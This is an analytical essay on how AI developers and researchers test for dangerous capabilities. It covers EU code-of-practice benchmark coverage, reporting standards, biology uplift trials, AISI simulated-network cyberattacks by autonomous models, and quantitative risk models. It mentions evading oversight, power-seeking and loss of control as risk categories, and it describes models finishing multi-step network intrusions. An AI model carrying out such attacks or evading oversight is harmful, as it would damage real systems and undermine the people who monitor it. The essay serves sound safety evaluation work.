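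In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model with the existing level of protection, but that its process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision for Opus 5. A company can reach the right conclusion without good tests by reasoning that the new model resembles the previous one, which caused no disaster, but that reasoning fails for the first model that is much more capable than its predecessor.

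### What the EU asks for and what common benchmarks cover

The European Union's AI Act typically decides which models need the most scrutiny by how much computing the developer used to train them. It doesn't use test scores for this. Developers of such models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes the code as a continuous cycle in which developers identify possible harms, estimate how likely and how severe they are, reduce them, keep monitoring the model after release and report serious incidents.

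The code names four large-scale risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists capabilities and tendencies to evaluate. Prandi and colleagues count 13 capabilities, such as planning far ahead or evading human oversight, and nine tendencies, such as making things up or seeking power. Developers should also consider how the setting in which a model is used affects the risk. For example, a model that can write malicious code is more worrying if it can also run the code and reach the internet.

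Prandi and colleagues studied how much of this list common benchmarks cover. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and BBQ (a test of social bias), by which of the 22 items each question tested. Human experts had labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

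| Ability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The large counts in the table are less reliable than the small ones. Gemini classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a model's tendency to use its abilities harmfully. This is hard to believe, because the exam tests academic knowledge, such as the anatomy of hummingbird tendons. The study also counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, although the benchmark has 15,908. The extra questions are probably practice questions that come with the data.

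Neither problem makes the zeros much less reliable. Extra questions only give a benchmark more chances to cover a subject. Across all capabilities, Gemini missed about a quarter of the labels that the experts had assigned. If five questions tested for evading oversight, and Gemini had an independent one-in-four chance of missing each, it would miss all five about once in a thousand times. It could still have missed them systematically, for example by applying a wrong definition of evading oversight.

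The study is much less informative about how well developers test for these dangers. It covers general benchmarks, none of which is presented as a test for self-copying. Its survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a specialised biology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the researchers left that test out of the 194,955 questions. Researchers have also published tests of some of the missing abilities, such as TasteVal, which tests how well models design AI experiments. The study does establish that a developer can't satisfy the code by reporting good scores on well-known benchmarks.

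One of its summary figures shows that a large number of questions can easily give false comfort. The researchers say that 88.2% of the 194,955 questions bear on harmful manipulation, but they counted every question about factual errors and bias as relevant to manipulation. Only 642 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone.

### Reporting enough for others to check

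Companies often publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities without the details readers need to interpret them. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* is an attempt to fix this for benchmarks in chemistry and biology. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

Under the standard, a company should say which danger a test relates to and what result would rule the capability in or out. It should give an example question, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to get the model's best performance. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects an incapable model, a weak prompt or a refusal. The company should also say how the results led to its conclusion, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how long its staff had to study the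 results before release and whether they disagreed.

A company that states in advance which score would rule out a danger can't easily loosen that threshold after seeing the results. If the model scores above it, the company has to explain why it still considers the model safe, as Anthropic had to do with Opus 4.6.

Some details, such as questions about how to make a pathogen, could help an attacker. The standard recommends that companies give these details to an independent body, which can then confirm in the report that it has seen them.

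*STREAM (ChemBio)* assesses how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. So a company could meet every requirement with a saturated benchmark, though a careful reader would be able to see that it was saturated.

### Whether the tests are good enough for the job

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that companies use benchmark scores to justify deployment, safety certificates and legal compliance without showing that the scores are valid. He focuses on tests of AI agents, which often use computer-generated tasks, simulated users and automatic grading. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of what the test should measure, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, is left. Caban presents this as a rough way of thinking rather than a proven law, which is appropriate because there is no agreed way to measure how much validity survives each stage. His underlying complaint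 is sound, since 26 of the 55 papers he surveyed did not report how often graders agreed after allowing for chance.

For danger tests, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. Caban cites a test of airline booking in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. In a danger test, that kind of error would make a harmless model look dangerous, and the developer would waste money on safeguards. The faulty coding tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified often rejected correct solutions. In a danger test, that error would make a dangerous model look harmless. A cautious company should therefore worry more about its test marking correct answers wrong.

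*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) examines how tests become less informative over time. In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI systems, and less informative if the systems have already seen it. As AI improves, writing useful questions takes more skilled experts, and private companies spend too little on such questions because much of the benefit goes to others. Esposito and Zhang recommend secret questions, published procedures and independent management, supported by public money. Part of their evidence on the cost of experts comes from micro1, a company that supplies them.

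The argument that saturated tests need harder replacements applies more strongly to rankings than to thresholds. A ranking needs new questions whenever the best models improve, but a threshold can stay where it is. If a test requires the ability that the threshold describes, a model that answers everything correctly has crossed the threshold, and no harder version is needed. Saturation is a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities mainly because most of them are easier than the real task.

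Companies and regulators also have a good reason not to wait for better measures. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Benchmarks can give a warning within days of a model's training, as they did with Astra, and developers can run the same questions on the previous model to see how much has changed. Caban considers such tests less valid than people assume, but not worthless.

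The companies also say they don't rely on benchmarks alone. OpenAI combines quick automated tests with occasional deeper investigations, and Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests as one part of a wider assessment. Prandi and colleagues want regulators to ask for a similar mix, including monitoring after release and attempts by experts to make the model misbehave.

This is a strong defence when a high score leads a company to investigate further or add safeguards. A false alarm then has real but limited drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems, and Constantin puts the extra computing needed for its new monitoring at about 20%. The defence is weaker when a company uses a low score to justify releasing a model without further safeguards. If that score is too low, nobody may look for the mistake until someone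 has used the model to cause harm.

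## Biology tests compared with laboratory trials

Biology is one of the few fields where researchers have tested models of the same generation in three ways: alone on a written test, as an aid to people answering test questions, and as an aid to people doing laboratory work. In 2025 a leading model outscored nearly all the virologists tested on questions in their own specialties. Novices also answered biology questions much better with models than without them. But in the laboratory, novices with models were no more likely to finish the work than those with only the internet.

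### Virologists and models on the same questions

A team led by Jasper Götting of SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions are about how to solve difficult practical problems in virology experiments. Of the 279 questions, 172 need an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new model from the company Reflection AI.

Each question has a list of statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies all the true ones. This scoring makes guessing almost useless, but it also gives good experts low scores. Someone who judged each statement correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, would get 24% of five-statement questions right. On the 107 questions without images, experts scored 21.1%.

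The experts had reasonable working conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who set the baselines for this and similar tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues.

A specialist in one family of viruses may know little about another, so the test's creators compared the models with each expert on questions in that expert's own specialty. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts in this comparison in early 2025. The comparison is fairer than many of those behind the "PhD-level" label, because o3 could not win just by knowing a little about every subject.

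The 94% is o3's rank among experts, and it doesn't show how often o3 was right. If most experts score around 20%, a model can beat nearly all of them and still get more than half the questions wrong. Those wrong answers matter a lot to a novice, who may not be able to tell good answers from bad ones.

o3 is now an old model, and newer ones have also caught up with experts on longer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on work that combines biology with programming, reports that the leading models match or exceed experts. It leaves out tasks that a model refused, so the scores describe what the models can do rather than what they will agree to do.

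Models do less well when they have to decide what a laboratory should do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks made from real records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees the records up to a decision and has to commit to the next step. The researchers grade its answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

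The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one. They often did better after a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't see that it applied. The test is small and comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and a laboratory's actual decision is not always the best one.

### Novices answering test questions

A model's own score doesn't show how much it helps someone else. Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and Scale AI, gave novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. All the tasks were *in silico*, meaning people could do them on a computer, and were relevant to biosecurity because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

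Ten of the study's participants, who had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and without them. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks. Each of them typically did one task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those working with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while those working without models could use the internet but no AI.

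The abstract reports that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure in the same terms. But the figure is best read as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. The largest improvement on any of the eight task sets was about fourfold, so the overall share of correct answers could hardly have risen more.

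How much a given odds ratio raises accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. If novices get 5% of questions right without a model, multiplying their odds by 4.16 raises their accuracy to 18%, or 3.6 times as much. If they start at 40%, the same odds ratio raises it to about 73%, which is less than twice as much.

The gain is large even on this reading, and it appeared on nearly all the task sets. Researchers had expert scores for four sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The experts worked without models, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a model is better than an expert with one. The time limits may also have favoured the novices on some questions.

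The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The Oxford medical trial also found that models did better alone than when people consulted them about symptoms, but there the models gave people no advantage over a search engine. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues gave each participant a written question, which a novice could show to several models and compare the replies without understanding much of the biology. People in the medical trial had to work out what to tell the model.

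The study is a limited guide to what novices in general would do. All the results on written and multiple-choice questions come from ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most novices would. A few participants also found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early for one task set.

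The study may have understated the benefit in one respect. For a long virology task, the researchers gave every novice the published paper the task was based on, and finding that paper might have been one of the things a model helped with most.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested whether similar models would help novices with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the randomised trial, which was the largest public one of its kind at the time. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet without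 AI.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

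There were five tasks. Three of them, which the researchers called the core sequence, stood in for the main stages of making a virus from its genetic code. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that can't reproduce by itself. Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Active Site gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
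|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four people with models and five people without them completed the core sequence. One more success in the group with models would have made the two groups nearly equal.

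The other results slightly favor the group with models, which did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, more people succeeded with models than without. People with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

The difference in growing cells was close to statistical significance (P = 0.059), and it became significant when the researchers included only participants who attended nearly all the sessions. But they used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit, and the more common two-sided test would have given weaker results. The study also compared several tasks, so the chance that at least one would show a difference by luck was higher than the P value for a single task.

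### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so the trial's estimate of the models' effect is imprecise. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The main outcome is especially sensitive to luck because it depends on whether the same people succeeded at several hard tasks. In the group with models, 12 people assembled the DNA and about 14 produced the virus, but only four did both and also grew the cells. A different overlap between the people who assembled the DNA and those who produced the virus could have reversed the result without changing the success rate on any single task.

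The researchers had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. Given the success rate they actually saw without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of success.

The trial is much better at ruling out high success rates than at showing whether the models helped at all. If novices with these models had a 27% chance of completing the core sequence, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. So the trial gives strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of such novices to do this work within eight weeks.

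Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a statistical method that lets the easier tasks inform the estimates for the harder ones. It estimated that models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. (The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one from the simpler analysis by coincidence.)

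A modest benefit is a reasonable best guess, because the analysis behind it uses much more data than the nine successes alone. But the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the results. It also assumes that how much models help people on easy tasks is evidence of how much they help on hard ones. The DNA task, where models gave no advantage in final success, is a reason to doubt this.

### The Los Alamos pilot

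A smaller laboratory study had a result that was more favorable to the model, and therefore potentially more worrying. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria.

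Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, the group using it would lead by at least this much about one time in four by chance. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had finished. The paper reports that three people in the other group had finished, but its account of the attempts adds up to two.

The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, so even the success rates without AI don't show what novices can do unaided. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and argue that such research should aim to explain how a model helps or fails, not to reach statistical significance. Their observations do help somewhat with this. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.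 But a company deciding whether a model gives novices meaningful help also needs to know how large the effect is, and a study of ten people is too small to show that.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results of the larger trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. These are the median forecasts of how many participants would complete the core sequence:

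| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate. That ratio is within the trial's margin of error, but the predicted success rate of 27% is outside it.

The virologists made the largest errors, mostly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI. They expected a smaller relative benefit from models than the superforecasters did. Years of practice may make it hard to remember how difficult the work is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be partly chance.

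The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change makes sense because the trial covered a few laboratory skills, and an outbreak depends on many other factors.

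### Missing skill or bad advice

One explanation for the gap between test and laboratory results is that written questions don't measure physical skill. Olvera argues this in *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as how a liquid should feel as it enters a pipette. According to Olvera, biologists learn it from a mentor and through many failures, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move liquids correctly.

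The trial supports only part of this account. Practice clearly mattered, but novices could get much of it alone. Few participants could measure liquids accurately at first, and on the second day the researchers relaxed the requirement for moving on to other tasks. But about four in five eventually met the standard without a teacher. More than half of the participants without AI also grew human cells, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on a mentor.

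In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work with SecureBio, warn against relying on people's inexperience to prevent the misuse of biology. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The results for the easier tasks fit that argument, but very few novices completed all the core tasks in eight weeks, even with every material and machine supplied, so basic skills were not enough for most of them.

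Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with a planning stage that people can do entirely on a computer.

In the original analysis, 60 people with models got as far as requesting materials, and 56 of them had chosen the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several options and, according to their notebooks, often used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 people had tried a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among the original 56.

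The 41% may be too high for the participants as a whole, because people who chose a workable plan were probably more capable in other ways too. Even so, the reanalysis is good evidence that lack of manual skill was not the only problem. About half of the people who requested materials failed to reach a workable plan, and planning was the part of the task where a model should have helped most.

The models did well on written biology tests but gave wrong answers to a problem that needed no physical skill. This also weakens the idea that the tests measured knowledge accurately and left out only the physical work. As in the medical trial, people had to decide what to tell the model, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed poorly when prompts were badly written.

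The way participants used the models probably limited how much the models helped. Most questions on the Virology Capabilities Test include an image, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

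However, people who used the models more, or who uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. If lack of use were the main problem, heavier users should have done better. One possible reason they didn't is that struggling users asked for help more often.

### Newer models and the speed of trials

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the transcripts, and they expect that future trials could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, particularly for planning, but correct advice in a replayed conversation doesn't show that more novices would finish the work, because some of them would still choose the wrong option or fail at the bench.

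The forecasters were more cautious. After they learned the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They may have overcorrected for their earlier mistake. Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, although the trial shows that such improvements may not carry over to the laboratory.

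Trials are too slow to run before each release. In METR's account of the trial's lessons, one of its researchers says the trial took a team of four more than a year of full-time work. Four new leading models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions.

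METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the quicker benchmarks mean. If novices' success rose with a particular test score across three trials, a company could use that score to estimate the effect of its next model. One trial can't establish such a relationship because it provides only a single data point, in this case high test scores with little or no measurable benefit. The proposal also works only for models whose safeguards the developer can strengthen after release, which excludes models that anyone can download.

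Test makers are also trying to make biology tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. These data are closer to what a participant in the trial would have shown a model than the tidy charts in published papers are. But the tasks don't require anyone to decide which photograph to take or to carry out the advice.

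Robots could make a lack of physical skill matter less. *ABC-Bench* reports an experiment in which a laboratory robot successfully assembled DNA using instructions written by a model. A trial of people working by hand would not measure that kind of help.

### Whether novices are the right people to study

The trial tested people with little or no specialist training, the group that several companies' risk thresholds describe. Some biosecurity researchers think this is the wrong group. They argue that a person with some training is more likely to notice a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question, so a model could help that person long before it could help a beginner. Companies that wait until beginners succeed may recognize the risk too late.

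Two past attacks give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher.

The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million were willing to try to cause a deadly outbreak, 100 million adults would include about 100 such people, while a profession of 100,000 would have only a one-in-ten chance of including even one. A model that raised everyone's chance of success by the same number of percentage points would add about a thousand times as much danger through the general population as through the profession.

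Models probably don't help everyone equally, though. If a model raised a novice's chance of success by 0.001 percentage points and an expert's by five points, experts would account for more of the added danger even though there are fewer of them. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how close a novice's chance of completing the whole job is to zero. The trial didn't measure that chance, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks.

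Evidence about experts is also limited. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says only that the benefit may depend on the user's expertise. Hong and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems worked well with trained researchers, but in the earlier trial with 50 physicians, access to a model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning.

A laboratory trial with experts would be harder to run. METR notes that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also vary much more than beginners do, so two randomly chosen groups could easily be unequal. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten non-scientists. Researchers would then compare each expert's two results, with half the experts using the model first so that practice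 didn't favour either condition.

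## Cyber tests and the step from scores to estimated harm

In the biology trial, novices had to turn a model's advice into work at a laboratory bench. A cyberattack doesn't need this step, because an AI agent can run the commands itself. Cyber tests can therefore resemble a real attack much more closely than exam questions do. But most of them leave out the people who would try to stop the attack, and even a realistic test does not measure how much damage the attack would cause.

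### Separate challenges and a simulated network

Cybench, a benchmark from 2024, has 40 challenges in the style of "capture the flag", a contest in which players look for weaknesses in a system to retrieve hidden text. It measures each challenge's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranges from a few minutes to about a day. This measure is rough, since some challenges take a long time because they are tedious rather than hard. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the eight models in the first evaluation solved some challenges that had taken people less than 11 minutes, but none solved a harder one without guidance. By the autumn of 2025, the best models could solve more than half of the 40.

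A model that solves 20 of these challenges has found weaknesses in 20 unrelated systems. In a real attack, each step usually depends on the one before it, so getting stuck at one step can stop the whole attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, to test this. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

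If each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, that chance would need to be about 96% for a model to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98% for it to finish 60%.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the gap. The newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before. Cooling Tower focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was poor evidence that it couldn't attack industrial systems.

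### What the simulated network leaves out

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could on its own attack at least small, weakly defended company systems if someone had already given it access to the network. AISI cannot say for sure whether it could attack a well-defended system, because nobody watches the simulated networks for intruders, they lack defensive software that real companies often have, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

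Active defenders could greatly reduce an attack's chance of success. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, an attack that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time would succeed only about 12% of the time. A more cautious model might do better, but the test doesn't reward caution, so the score doesn't measure how well a model would avoid detection.

The results may also understate what a determined attacker could do. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving as they approached that limit, so someone with a larger budget might finish more often.

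AISI plans to add active defences to its networks, partly because tests without them will soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. Its separate tasks have already stopped doing so. Mythos Preview solved, on every attempt, all six tasks that AISI expects to take an expert eight hours or more.

### One score, several amounts of harm

These invented figures for a single kind of attack show how much a test result leaves open:

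| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 5% | $2 million | $10 million |
| AI doubles the success rate | 100 | 10% | $2 million | $20 million |
| AI also triples the number of attempts | 300 | 10% | $2 million | $60 million |
| Better defences then halve the success rate | 300 | 5% | $2 million | $30 million |

The AI model could have the same test score in each of the last three rows, because the score relates mainly to the success rate. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to attack and can access the model, and the last row depends on what the defenders do. A company that tracked only the success rate would see it return to 5% in the last row and might think nothing had changed, although the losses had tripled.

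### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to produce such estimates for real kinds of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios.

The researchers first choose a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a kind of attack. In one of the nine scenarios, attackers at the third of five skill levels hold a small company's data to ransom. The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to be of little help, so the nine are not a fair sample of cybercrime. This selection partly explains any finding that AI increases the danger in most of them.

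The second step is to break the scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The researchers then divide the chance of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' aims into 14 categories. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so improvements multiply. If six stages each succeed 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 12% of the time. If AI raises each stage to 80%, that rises to about 26%. But if one stage succeeds only 5% of the time, the whole attack can't succeed more often than that, even if the other five stages always work. An average score over many challenges doesn't show whether a model helps with the weakest stage.

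In the third step, the researchers estimate what each factor would be if attackers got no real benefit from AI. They use records of past attacks from sources such as the police and security companies, and an expert reviews the numbers. The records are incomplete because criminals don't disclose their failed attacks and victims often don't report being attacked.

Next they choose indicators, which are test results that could show how much an AI model would change each factor. They considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple-choice or a language model marked the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. The second is a set of 40 real flaws from programmes in which companies reward outsiders for finding them. Several of the scenarios involve deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests, so the estimates for those stages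 rest on tests of other skills.

The fifth step connects the indicators to the factors. Experts estimate, for example, how likely a stage would be to succeed if a particular challenge were the hardest that the attackers' model could solve, then do the same for harder challenges. For the small-company ransom scenario, nine cybersecurity experts each gave 50 estimates with ranges and revised them after a discussion. Human experts were too scarce for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. One real expert checked the results for implausible values.

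Finally, a computer combines the estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure. Drawing all the values from the same expert each time matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too.

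Once the experts have finished, anyone can look up the estimated damage for a new model's score without reconvening them. This is the method's main appeal, but the estimate can't be better than the experts' opinion of what the score means.

### Experts who disagree about the same score

An earlier pilot study tested the fifth step on its own. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked seven cybersecurity experts how likely a crime group would be to succeed at one stage of an attack on a large company, creating and deploying malicious software. Forecasters had estimated that a group without AI would succeed 25% of the time. The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% for a group using the models available at the time, and at 40% to 65% for a group using a model that could solve nearly every task in Cybench.

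It is more accurate to count five experts, because the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts had only 15 minutes, including discussion, for each of five challenges. They also saw the challenges in order of difficulty, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time.

The experts worked in two groups that drew different conclusions from the same information. The fourth challenge had taken the fastest human team about four hours. All three experts in the first group thought the criminals would succeed 55% to 60% of the time if a model could solve it, while both in the second group said 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. The second group thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about messy real projects, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of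 a model.

Discussion widened the gap between the groups' average estimates for that challenge from 18 to 25 percentage points, because estimates within each group moved closer together. Close agreement among a panel of experts may therefore partly reflect who happened to be in the same discussion.

Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, and that researchers need tests closer to the real activity. AISI's simulated network addresses part of the second group's objection, because each step leads to the next. But the network tests a model working alone, whereas the experts had to imagine criminals using a model.

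### Results for nine kinds of attack

In the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected yearly damage in seven scenarios. The largest increase was for amateurs who trick people with fraudulent messages. A hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised the expected damage well above the 2025 level.

Of the four factors, the one that contributed most to the increase for one kind of attack often mattered little for another, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. If these estimates are roughly right, tests that only help estimate an attack's chance of success miss much of the added risk.

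In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransom attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. Claude, in the role of the experts, argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall came from how Claude expressed uncertainty. Its ranges were often narrower than the baseline's in a way that left out rare, large losses. For example, if an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $20 million, the average loss is $2.9 million. Someone who gives a narrow range around $1 million leaves out the larger loss and cuts the average by almost two-thirds, without meaning to claim that attacks have become less harmful.

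Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransom scenario with the small company, so their estimates can be compared directly. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiplied, and in some cases the human experts' estimates implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, although nobody knows whether the human experts were right. One human expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of their estimate for attackers without it, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline.

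Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them. The models assume that defences stay the same while attackers improve. This assumption would tend to overstate the damage in the long run, but it may be reasonable for a short period if attackers adopt AI faster than defenders, as the researchers expect.

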